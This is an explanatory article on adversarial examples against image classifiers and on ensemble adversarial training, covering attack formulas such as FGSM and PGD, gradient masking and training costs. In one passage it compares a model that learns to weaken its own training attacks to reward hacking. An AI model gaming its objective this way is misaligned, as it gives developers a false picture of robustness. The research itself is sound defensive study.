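# Training on precomputed attacks from fixed models, and ensemble adversarial training

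## What are adversarial examples, and why is training against them expensive?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that give a picture one label from a fixed list. The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the classifier throughout training and teaches it to label the attacked pictures correctly. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), counts this among the most promising defences and gives lower accuracy as its drawback. It also takes more computing time, because the usual method builds new attacks against the current state of the model for every batch of training data. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) proposed avoiding some of this computation by drawing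 some of the attacks from other models that have finished training and no longer change.

### A panda and a budget

The example that most introductions repeat comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the figure. The two pictures look the same to a person. The noise changed each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step in an 8-bit image. A standard 8-bit file could not store the change, according to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018).

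The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much an image may be changed. Here it caps the change to any single pixel value. For a clean image x and a change δ, the rule is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value. The main experiments on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, allow ε = 16/256, so each pixel value may change by up to about 6% of its range, far more than in the panda picture.

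A budget can also be too large to be meaningful. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey. Tramèr and colleagues concede that resisting attacks within a fixed budget is not an end in itself for secure machine learning, but they use it because it is the standard measure.

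Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such small changes can have large effects because they add up across pixels. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the products. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises that sum by εmn, where n is the number of pixels and m the average size of a weight. A handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels, so with ε = 0.25, a quarter of the pixel range, the sum rises by 196 times the average weight size. Random noise of the same size does very little, because its effects on the sum mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear around a given input for the same attack to work.

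In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared random noise with adversarial perturbations. Their classifier still got about half the digits right under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them. It got none right under perturbations less than a tenth as strong that they had computed specifically for that classifier.

### What the attacker can see

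A white-box attack uses the parameters and gradients of the model under attack, called the target model. According to NIST, such attacks are useful even where no real attacker would have that much access, because they test a system against the worst case.

A transfer attack needs no access to the target. The attacker computes the perturbation on a second model, called the source model, and then applies the perturbed image to the target. In a query attack, the attacker cannot see inside the target but can send it inputs, and uses the labels or confidence scores it returns to improve the perturbation. Many papers call both kinds of attack "black-box", which can mislead. When Tramèr and colleagues report black-box robustness, they mean robustness to transfer attacks, and they say they did not test query attacks.

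Any of these attacks may also be adaptive, meaning that the attacker knows which defence the target uses and designs the attack around it.

Papers report attack results in different ways. The error rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model misclassifies, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that work, but researchers often count only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, so it can differ from the error rate.

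### The two-level objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small on clean data. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average loss small on the worst image within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here f is the classifier with parameters θ, (x, y) is an image and its true label drawn from the data distribution D, and L is the loss, which is high when the classifier gives the true label little probability. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the allowed change δ that raises the loss on this image the most. In the outer minimisation, the developer chooses θ to make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average. Mądry and colleagues wrote the objective in this form, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still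 starts from it.

If the inner maximum of the loss is small enough for an image, no allowed perturbation can fool the model on it. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses the output of a particular attack instead, and the guarantee then depends on how close that attack comes to the maximum. Mądry and colleagues argued that repeated gradient steps come close enough. They restarted such an attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that their search could not rule out isolated points with far higher loss.

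For the outer problem, the developer computes the attacked image, treats it as fixed, and takes an ordinary training step on it. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, implies that this step reduces the worst-case loss, provided the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks. Mądry and colleagues trained networks this way anyway, and the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

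### One-step and multi-step attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, uses one gradient computation:

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase the loss, and how steeply the loss rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, as +1 or −1. Multiplying by ε sets the change in every pixel to the maximum allowed, and adding the result to the image moves it toward higher loss, away from the true label y. For a two-class linear model, this is exactly the worst perturbation allowed.

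Step-LL, the single-step least-likely class method, aims at a particular wrong answer:

$$x^{adv} = x - \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),\,y_{LL})\big)$$

y_LL is the class the model considers least likely for the clean image, and the minus sign means the step reduces the loss for that class. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, preferred this method to FGSM for training on ImageNet. FGSM uses the true label to build its perturbation, so a model trained on FGSM images can learn to infer the label from the perturbation, which Kurakin and colleagues called label leaking. They noticed it because their model was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones.

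Multi-step attacks repeat small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

The image after t steps is xᵗ, and the attacker computes a new gradient there each time, so the attack can follow the curvature of the loss surface. The step size α is smaller than the budget. If a pixel's total change exceeds the budget, the projection Π moves it back to the edge of the budget. The attack is called I-FGSM if it starts from the clean image and PGD (projected gradient descent) if it starts from a random point inside the budget. All of these methods also clip pixel values to the valid range.

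The extra steps make the attack much stronger. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues measured error rates of 63% to 69% under FGSM across a wide range of perturbation sizes. The iterative version of Step-LL fooled the model on more than 99% of images.

### Attacks carry over between models

An adversarial example made on one model often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues computed perturbations on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units, and a separate network with layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of the resulting images. When they computed the perturbations on the smaller network instead, the larger one misclassified only 6.6%. Stronger random noise caused no errors in either network. Some adversarial examples still transferred when the two networks were trained on different halves of the training data.

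Tramèr and colleagues report error rates for full-sized ImageNet models at ε = 16/256. Inception v3, a Google classifier with ordinary training, misclassifies 22.0% of clean images. A white-box Step-LL attack raises its error rate to 69.6%. Step-LL images made from Inception v4, a related model, raise it to 43.8%, and images from Inception ResNet v2 raise it to 42.1%. An attacker without access to the target can therefore cause a little under half of the increase in error that full access allows, even with a one-step attack, the kind that takes the least compute. Kurakin and colleagues had found that multi-step attacks, though strong against the model that produced them, transferred to other models less reliably than one-step attacks.

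A defender can use the same property. If an adversarial image computed on a source model also fools the target, it approximately solves the inner maximisation in the training objective, so the defender can train on it without computing an attack on the target.

### From a pool of examples to multi-step training

Szegedy and colleagues were the first to show that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples and to train on them as a remedy. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the training set of a small MNIST network, continually replacing part of the pool with new ones. Test error on clean digits fell below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% with dropout, a standard technique for preventing overfitting. Their attack solved a slow optimisation problem for each image, which made larger experiments impractical.

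FGSM removed that obstacle, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it to train on an equal mix of the clean loss and the loss on FGSM images, generating new images against the current model at every step. For their type of network on MNIST, the error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Kurakin and colleagues applied one-step adversarial training to ImageNet. They used 50 machines, replaced half of each 32-image batch with Step-LL images, and drew the perturbation size at random for each image, because a model trained at one fixed ε resisted only that ε. At ε = 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, accuracy under Step-LL rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. Under the multi-step version of the same attack, however, the trained model's accuracy was only 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary model. They also tried training on multi-step attacks, but saw no benefit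 from the extra computation and suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

Mądry and colleagues then made multi-step training work, though on smaller images. Their MNIST network, trained against 40-step PGD, kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they ran, at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a widened network trained against 7-step PGD kept 45.8% accuracy at ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. As Kurakin and colleagues had guessed, network size mattered. Small networks trained the same way learned nothing useful and predicted a single class for every input. So by mid-2017, a method that needed less computation ran on ImageNet but was vulnerable to multi-step attacks, and nobody had yet run the more robust multi-step method at that scale.

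### Counting the passes

Training computation can be measured in passes, where one pass is a forward and backward computation over one batch. Ordinary training takes one pass per batch. Each step of an attack needs a gradient with respect to the image, which takes one pass, and the parameter update takes one more. Training on a fresh K-step attack therefore takes about K + 1 passes per batch. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the same count. One-step training takes 2 passes, 7-step training 8, and 10-step training 11. Attacking only half of each batch, as Kurakin and colleagues did, halves the extra computation.

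This count slightly overestimates the computation, because an attack step does not need gradients for the weights. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) puts a 10-step training iteration at the equivalent of 27 forward computations, nine times the 3 needed for an ordinary iteration. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports similar ratios in measured time, with 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for the 7-step version, just under seven times as long. But robust models can also need more epochs to converge, and *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports total training times close to 100 times longer than normal.

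Ordinary training on ImageNet already takes a long time, and adversarial training multiplies it. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) was the first paper to scale multi-step PGD training to ImageNet, using 53 machines with one P100 GPU each. Shafahi and colleagues wrote that only laboratories with hundreds of GPUs could do such training.

Faster methods came later. Shafahi and colleagues used the backward pass of each parameter update to improve the perturbation too, and repeated each batch several times so that the perturbation could build up. On CIFAR-10, this took 785 minutes and matched the robustness of 7-step training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to FGSM but started it from a random point inside the perturbation budget. They trained an ImageNet model in 12 hours that kept 43% accuracy under PGD at ε = 2/255, about an eighth of the budget in the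 experiments of Tramèr and colleagues.

Neither recipe existed in 2017, but the transfer results suggested another, which was to compute the attacks once, on other models. A developer computes the gradients of a few trained classifiers on every training image, stores the results, and mixes the attacked images into later batches. Suppose training runs for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. Computing a fresh 10-step attack on every image in each epoch adds the work of 1,000 ordinary epochs, while computing one-step attacks once on three models whose parameters stay fixed adds the work of about three. Tramèr and colleagues cared more about another advantage of fixed models. A model that trains on its own one-step attacks can learn to make them weaker, but it can't influence attacks from fixed models in this way.

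## Why does a model trained on its own one-step attacks learn to weaken them?

A one-step attack depends entirely on one gradient, and in one-step adversarial training that gradient comes from the model being trained. Each parameter update therefore changes both how the model classifies attacked images and how strong the next attack will be. Training can lower the loss by improving the classification or by weakening the attack.

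### Two solutions with the same low loss

The ideal objective minimises the highest loss anywhere inside the perturbation budget. One-step training replaces that maximum with the loss at the single point the attack returns:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x^{adv}_\theta),\,y\big)\Big],\qquad x^{adv}_\theta = x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

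The subscript on the attacked image is a reminder that θ helps to produce it. Tramèr and colleagues point out that, for a flexible enough network, this objective has at least two very different solutions. In one, no allowed perturbation causes a high loss, so the model is robust:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x^{adv}_\theta),y\big)\approx\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\approx 0$$

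In the other, which they call degenerate, the attack returns a harmless image while harmful ones remain within the budget:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x^{adv}_\theta),y\big)\ll\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)$$

The training loss is close to zero in both cases, so it cannot tell them apart.

A one-pixel image illustrates the degenerate solution. Suppose the loss is 5 if the pixel moves down by ε and 0.1 if it moves up by ε. On an ordinary model, the loss rises as the pixel starts to move down, so FGSM moves it down and reaches a loss of 5. Training could fix this by lowering the loss on that side, but it could also bend the loss curve in a narrow strip around the original value, reversing the slope at that point. FGSM then moves the pixel up by the full ε, where the loss is 0.1. The training loss has fallen from 5 to 0.1, but moving the pixel down by ε still gives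 a loss of 5.

A multi-step attack is much harder to weaken in this way, because after its first small step it computes a new gradient from a point that may lie outside the strip. A linear model can't weaken attacks this way, since its gradient is the same everywhere.

The developer treats the attacked image as fixed when computing each update, so no single update is directed at weakening the attack. The weakness appears when the changed model is used to generate the next attack. Once a step along the gradient is harmless, the loss on attacked images is small and has little further influence on training, so, as Tramèr and colleagues note, the objective doesn't push the model out of this state. Their argument shows that this degenerate solution exists and that training can get stuck there. Their evidence that training actually ends up near it comes from measurements of finished models. They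 compare the behaviour to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its formal objective by doing something its designer did not intend.

### How much of the worst loss the attack finds

The main test case is an ImageNet model now usually called v3-adv, an Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues trained on its own Step-LL attacks. Tramèr and colleagues trained an Inception ResNet v2, called IRv2-adv, the same way.

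Tramèr and colleagues compared the loss from Step-LL with the loss from a multi-step attack on 1,000 random test images. On average, Step-LL reached 19% of the multi-step loss on the ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on v3-adv. For the Inception ResNet v2 pair, the figure fell from 17% to 8%. The multi-step attack only gives a lower bound on the maximum loss, so Step-LL's share of the true maximum may be smaller still.

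"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" words this result confusingly. It says that Step-LL gets "within 19%" of the best loss on the ordinary model, and that the figure drops to 7% on v3-adv. Read literally, this would mean that the attack had improved, the opposite of the paper's conclusion. The paper's MNIST table describes the same quantity as a ratio between the two losses, and there it falls to 0% for two of the trained networks, which makes sense only if 0% means that the attack finds almost none of the available loss.

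Step-LL still fools the ordinary Inception v3 on most images, even though 19% looks low for an attack considered good enough to train on. This is possible because the loss has no upper limit, and an image can be misclassified long before its loss reaches the maximum.

The falling ratio is a problem because the maximum itself had not become tiny. Multi-step attacks fooled v3-adv almost as often as they fooled an ordinary model.

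Tramèr and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.13 on the ordinary model and 0.02 on v3-adv. If both attacks moved every pixel value by the full budget, these similarities would mean that they moved about 56% of the values in the same direction on the ordinary model and 51% on v3-adv. Two random perturbations would agree on 50%.

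### A steep gradient that points the wrong way

Gradient masking means that a model's gradients mislead an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist nearby. Some models, such as random forests (classifiers built from many decision trees), have no usable gradient. Tramèr and colleagues trained a random forest with 100 trees that classified 97.1% of clean MNIST digits correctly, but FGSM images computed on a neural network fooled it 99% of the time. Some defences instead make the gradient so small that the attacker's computation becomes numerically unstable.

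v3-adv fits neither description. The average size of its gradient is 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary Inception v3, so the loss around its inputs is steeper than before. To see what the steep gradient leads to, Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss of v3-adv around individual images, moving along its own gradient in one direction and along the gradient of another Inception model in the other. The surface bends sharply right next to the image, and the gradient there is a poor guide to the loss further out. In the MNIST version of this experiment, the loss rises quickly for a tiny step along the model's own gradient, but hardly changes over the full budget. A full-budget step along the other model's gradient produces a misclassified digit.

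The results of Kurakin and colleagues already showed a sign of this. Under Step-LL, v3-adv was 73.5% accurate at ε = 2 on the 0–255 scale, 74.5% at ε = 8 and 73.9% at ε = 16, so an attacker with eight times the budget did no more damage. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists this among the warning signs of masking, since a much larger budget should make an attack much more successful. The paper also distinguishes masking caused by the design of a defence, such as a processing step that gradients cannot pass through, from masking that a model learns, as v3-adv did, for which it cites Tramèr and colleagues.

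Label leaking, in which a model becomes more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, is a different problem from the degenerate solution, but the two may be connected. Kurakin and colleagues reported that label leaking vanished when the attack did not use the true label, and v3-adv was trained on Step-LL, which does not use it. But *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the effect even without true labels, and treats it as a natural result of one-step training. Its measurements suggest a mechanism close to the degenerate solution. In a network trained by the method of Kurakin and colleagues, the gradients at a clean image and at its FGSM copy were slightly negatively correlated for ε between 1 and 3. A step along the clean image's gradient can then lower the loss, which can cause label leaking.

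### Attacks from other models do more damage

Kurakin and colleagues had reason to think v3-adv was safe from transfer attacks, because it resisted one-step attacks and the multi-step attacks that defeated it transferred poorly between models. Tramèr and colleagues checked this by computing Step-LL images with ε = 16/256 on each of five ImageNet models and testing all five models on each set.

v3-adv misclassified 26.6% of the images computed on itself and 36.3% of those computed on Inception v4, a model without adversarial training. Since it misclassifies 22.0% of clean images anyway, its own attack added fewer than 5 points of error and the transferred attack added about 14. IRv2-adv showed the same pattern, with 21.4% error on its own images and 31.0% on those from Inception v4. The ordinary models all had the reverse pattern, and their own images did by far the most damage.

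A white-box attack that works properly should do at least as much harm as images borrowed from Inception v4, because an attacker with access to the parameters has the same budget and could use those same images. When the borrowed images do more harm, the budget must allow damaging perturbations that the attack using the model's own gradient missed. Athalye and colleagues list this as another sign of masking.

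Training gave v3-adv some real protection. The images from Inception v4 did about a third less damage to it than to the ordinary Inception v3. When each model was tested on its own Step-LL images, the damage to v3-adv appeared to be about 90% less. Testing v3-adv only against itself would therefore have greatly overestimated its robustness.

### Taking a random step first

If the misleading curvature lies only in a small region around the image, an attacker can leave that region before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues built a new attack on this idea, called R+FGSM. It spends part of the budget, α, on a random move and the rest on a gradient step from the new position:

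$$x' = x+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big),\qquad x^{adv} = x'+(\varepsilon-\alpha)\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(f_\theta(x'),\,y)\big)$$

The term N(0, I) is random noise drawn independently for every pixel value, and the attack uses only its sign. No pixel value can move by more than α + (ε − α) = ε, so the attack stays within the budget. It still needs only one gradient computation. The ImageNet version, R+Step-LL, takes its gradient step toward the least likely class instead.

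The ImageNet experiments used α = ε/2, so a pixel value moves by the full ε if the random step and the gradient step agree, and returns to its original value if they disagree. They should agree about half the time, so R+Step-LL leaves roughly half of the pixel values unchanged and ought to be weaker than Step-LL. Taking a smaller FGSM step of size ε − α, without the random step, did weaken the attack on every model that Tramèr and colleagues tried.

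The table gives error rates on 10,000 test images. The first three result columns are for white-box attacks. Iter-LL is the multi-step version of Step-LL, run here with two gradient steps.

| Model | Step-LL | R+Step-LL | Two-step Iter-LL | Strongest Step-LL from another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% | 39.2% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% | 43.8% |
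| v3-adv | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% | 36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% | 38.0% |
| IRv2-adv | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% | 31.0% |

The random step raised the error rate of v3-adv from 26.6% to 64.8%, so most of its apparent resistance to one-step attacks disappeared. It also raised the error rates of the ordinary models by 6 to 10 points, which suggests that loss surfaces are generally somewhat rougher near the data.

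On v3-adv, R+Step-LL did better than an attack with two gradient steps. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the gradient next to the image is worse than a random direction for finding adversarial examples. This conclusion holds for v3-adv but not for IRv2-adv, where the two-step attack was stronger, as it was on the ordinary models.

With the random step added, the white-box attack was again the strongest on every model. Tramèr and colleagues found that v3-adv misclassified 64.8% of the R+Step-LL images computed on v3-adv itself, but at most 34.0% of those computed on other models. The random step doesn't help an attacker without access to the target, because it makes the images transfer less well. R+Step-LL images from Inception v4 fooled v3-adv 31.4% of the time, compared with 36.3% for plain Step-LL.

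Tramèr and colleagues tried to fix this on MNIST by training on the new attack, R+FGSM. After 100 epochs their network was more than 90% accurate on R+FGSM images, but a 20-step PGD attack reduced its accuracy to 18.0%. The model had again learned to resist the attack it trained on without becoming robust. Wong and colleagues later got much better results by training on a similar attack with carefully tuned step sizes.

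### Weak attacks on every model

A simpler explanation would be overfitting, meaning that v3-adv has learned to withstand the perturbations it saw in training but not others. If so, those perturbations should still fool models that never trained on them.

Step-LL images computed on v3-adv, the Inception v3 trained on its own one-step attacks, fool other models less often than images computed on the ordinary Inception v3. The ordinary Inception ResNet v2 has an error rate of 19.6% on clean images, 38.0% on images from the ordinary v3, and 30.8% on images from v3-adv. The attack therefore adds about 18 points of error when computed on the ordinary v3 and about 11 when computed on v3-adv. Inception v4 shows a similar drop, from 39.2% to 31.1%. Neither Inception ResNet v2 nor Inception v4 had any adversarial training, so the images from v3-adv must be weaker in themselves. One-step training has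 changed the direction of the model's gradient, and a step in the new direction does less harm to image classifiers in general.

On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found that the gradient of an adversarially trained network often traces the shape of the digit, so the attack merely makes the digit fainter. They then set ε = 1, the whole pixel range, which replaces the image entirely with the signs of the gradient. The network still classified 43% of the digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Their MNIST attacks used the class the model predicted rather than the true label, so the gradient can carry information about the class even when the attacker doesn't supply it.

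In another experiment, Tramèr and colleagues searched around each of 500 correctly classified ImageNet images for up to 100 perturbations that fooled the model, were at right angles to each other, and were all partly aligned with the gradient. For the ordinary Inception v3, 30% of the images had more than 50 such perturbations. For v3-adv, with ε at 10 or more on the 0–255 scale, about 80% of the images had none, while most of the others had 90 or more. Those 80% may still be vulnerable, because the search follows the gradient and finds nothing where the gradient is misleading.

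### MNIST networks and input dropout

Tramèr and colleagues repeated the tests on small MNIST networks with ε = 0.3. Networks A, B and C are convolutional, meaning they scan the image with small filters, and D has only fully connected layers. B also uses input dropout, which randomly blanks out a fifth of the pixels during training, and the researchers trained a copy of B without it. The first two result columns give the loss FGSM reaches as a share of the loss a multi-step attack reaches, before and after one-step adversarial training. The other columns give the adversarially trained network's error rates.

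| Network | Share of loss, ordinary | Share of loss, trained | Own FGSM | Own R+FGSM | Strongest FGSM from another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17% | 0% | 2.2% | 14.8% | 10.7% |
| B, with input dropout | 25% | 8% | 11.6% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| B, without input dropout | 23% | 1% | 4.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
| C | 25% | 0% | 3.7% | 17.1% | 29.3% |
| D | 49% | 16% | 25.5% | 47.5% | 32.1% |

A, C and the copy of B without dropout show the same effects as v3-adv, but more strongly. FGSM finds almost none of the available loss, the random step multiplies the error rate, and transferred images do several times as much damage as the network's own. FGSM finds the largest share of the available loss on D, 16%. Tramèr and colleagues found D to be very close to linear, and a nearly linear network can curve its loss surface only slightly. Even so, the random step nearly doubles D's error rate.

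With input dropout, B shows neither warning sign. Its own FGSM images do more damage than transferred ones, and the random step does not make the attack stronger. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that input dropout varies the perturbations used in training, which makes it similar to training on a randomised one-step attack. Dropout in the intermediate layers did not have this effect.

The fix is only partial. FGSM still finds a much smaller share of the loss than it does on the ordinary B. Training also converges much more slowly, which leaves B with a fairly high error rate on its own FGSM images. Adding input dropout to A, C and D helped only marginally. Earlier work had found that input dropout considerably lowers accuracy on ImageNet, so Tramèr and colleagues did not use it there.

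Two other remedies deal with the cause directly. One is to train on a multi-step attack, which takes more computation but is harder for a small bend in the loss surface to weaken. The other is to take some of the attacks from models that training cannot change. On Inception v3, this raised the share of the loss that Step-LL finds from 7% to between 13% and 18%.

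## How does ensemble adversarial training work, and does precomputing save compute?

Ensemble adversarial training changes one step of the recipe that produced v3-adv. For each batch, the training program picks a model to attack at random from a small group, rather than always attacking the model in training. The group contains the model in training and a few static source models, which are classifiers that have already finished training. Tramèr and colleagues noted that a developer could compute the static models' attacks in advance, but they didn't do so in their experiments. At the training lengths they report, their Inception v3 models would have taken at least as much compute to train as v3-adv, even with precomputed attacks.

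### The procedure

1. The developer chooses several static source models, which have finished ordinary training on the same data.
2. For each batch, the program picks one source at random, either a static model or the model in training.
3. It computes Step-LL perturbations on that source for half of the images and replaces those images with their attacked copies. The true labels stay the same.
4. It updates the model in training on the mixed batch and leaves the static models alone.
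5. It repeats this with a newly drawn source until training converges.

The practice of attacking half of each batch comes from Kurakin and colleagues, who also tested other shares on batches of 32. With 4, 16 and 32 attacked images per batch, accuracy under Step-LL at ε = 16 was 65.8%, 75.4% and 75.8%, and clean accuracy was 78.3%, 77.6% and 76.3%. Attacking the whole batch instead of half therefore lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by only 0.4 points. They kept clean and attacked images together in each batch because their network used batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values using statistics of the current batch. They also gave each attacked image 0.3 times the weight of a clean one, so the attacked half made up about 23% of the total weight in the loss.

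Tramèr and colleagues trained three ImageNet models this way.

| Trained model | Static source models | Share of attacks from the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| v3-adv-ens3 | Inception v3, ResNet v2 (50 layers) | 1/3 |
| v3-adv-ens4 | Inception v3, ResNet v2 (50 layers), Inception ResNet v2 | 1/4 |
| IRv2-adv-ens | Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 | 1/3 |

The number in names like v3-adv-ens3 includes the model being trained, so v3-adv-ens3 had only two static sources. The paper describes rotating between the current model and "one of the pre-trained models", which could mean that half of the attacks came from the current model. But the shares it gives elsewhere, a third and a quarter, show that all sources were equally likely.

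None of the static models were adversarially trained. Each trained model's sources included an ordinary network with the same architecture. Tramèr and colleagues used three other classifiers (Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet v1 and a 101-layer ResNet v2) as holdout models, only to generate attacks for testing. All three belong to the same families as the training sources.

Because the source model is drawn at random, the same photograph can be altered by attacks from different models in different epochs. Tramèr and colleagues wanted this variety, but they considered it less important than preventing the model being trained from influencing the attacks.

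### Why training cannot weaken a fixed source

Write φ for the parameters of a static source and θ for those of the model in training. The attacked image and the loss on it are then:

$$x^{adv}_{\phi} = x-\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\phi(x),\,y_{LL})\big),\qquad \text{loss}=L\big(f_\theta(x^{adv}_{\phi}),\,y\big)$$

With a static source, the formula for the attacked image does not contain θ, so training does not change the attack. In ordinary one-step training the formula does contain θ, which is how a model can reach the degenerate solution. In the one-pixel example, the bend in the model's own loss curve does not affect the static source's gradient. If that gradient moves the pixel down, it does so in every epoch, and the loss stays at 5 until the model learns to classify the resulting image correctly.

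This applies only to the batches that a static model attacks. On the remaining third or quarter, the model still trains on its own one-step attacks and can still weaken them. The measurements fit this. Step-LL reached 7% of the multi-step loss on v3-adv, 13% on v3-adv-ens3, and 18% on v3-adv-ens4, which generated the smallest share of its own training attacks. It reached 8% on IRv2-adv and 14% on IRv2-adv-ens. Tramèr and colleagues also found that a two-step attack did more damage than R+Step-LL on the ensemble-trained models, but less on v3-adv.

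A static source also closes off only one way of lowering the loss without becoming robust. The model can still learn to handle the particular perturbations of two or three networks and remain vulnerable to others. Tramèr and colleagues addressed this worry with a theorem borrowed from domain adaptation, the study of models that train on data from some distributions and face data from another. Here the training distributions are the attacks from k static models, written 𝒜_train, and the new distribution is the attacks of an unknown future attacker, written 𝒜*. With probability at least 1 − p, every classifier h in the class ℋ that the developer could have trained satisfies:

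$$\big|\hat R(h,\mathcal A_{train})-R(h,\mathcal A^{*})\big|\;\le\;O\big(\sqrt{\ln(1/p)/N}\,\big)+2R_N(\mathcal H)+\mathrm{disc}_{\mathcal H}(\mathcal A_{train},\mathcal A^{*})$$

The left side is the gap between the average loss on the N training attacks and the expected loss on the future attacker's images. The terms on the right that contain N shrink as the training set grows. R_N(ℋ), the Rademacher complexity, measures how easily classifiers in ℋ can fit random labels.

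The remaining term, the discrepancy, measures how much the future attacks differ from the training attacks. Any two classifiers in ℋ agree on some fraction of the images from a static source and on some fraction of the future attacker's images. For each source, the discrepancy takes the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs of classifiers, then averages these differences over the sources. It is small when the difference in robustness between any two classifiers is similar on the training attacks and the future attacks.

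The theorem guarantees low error on future attacks only if they resemble the training attacks, and it gives no reason to expect that they will. Finding the discrepancy for a network the size of Inception v3 is infeasible because it would require searching all pairs of possible classifiers. The proof also assumes, for simplicity, that the model trains only on attacks from static models, though Tramèr and colleagues say that it extends easily to the full method. They concede that stronger guarantees looked out of reach for ImageNet, so they turned to experiments.

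"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" also discusses a proposal to train a separate network that generates the attacks, but predicts that it would need careful tuning because either the generator or the classifier could overpower the other.

### A different method with the same name

Other papers use "ensemble adversarial training" for a method that trains several classifiers together and averages their predictions. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, use the name this way and cite Tramèr and colleagues for it. Their classifier gives an image the label with the highest average probability across its M member networks:

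$$f_{en}(x)=\arg\max_{k}\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(x,k)$$

Here p_m(x, k) is the probability that network m gives to class k. During training, the developer attacks this average and updates every member on the resulting images. Because the members keep changing, the program has to recompute the attacks throughout training and can't store them in advance. At test time, all M networks must process each image.

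The ensemble in Tramèr and colleagues' method is a set of attack sources. Training produces a single classifier that works alone at test time, so the developer can delete the static models once training ends.

Voting ensembles and ensemble adversarial training also have different aims. Many designers of voting ensembles try to keep an attack on one member from fooling the others, for example by making the members' gradients point in different directions. Ensemble adversarial training needs attacks that transfer, because an attack from a static model teaches the new model little unless it also works against the new model. Li and colleagues judge their ensembles mainly by white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues designed their method for transfer attacks and reported that it did not resist stronger white-box attacks. A robustness figure for one method is therefore not evidence of the other's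 robustness.

### What precomputing saves

*Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning* (2022) describes the running time of adversarial training as the product of the gradient computations per image, the number of images and the number of epochs. Precomputing attacks reduces the computation per image, which lowers the total unless training needs enough extra epochs to cancel the saving.

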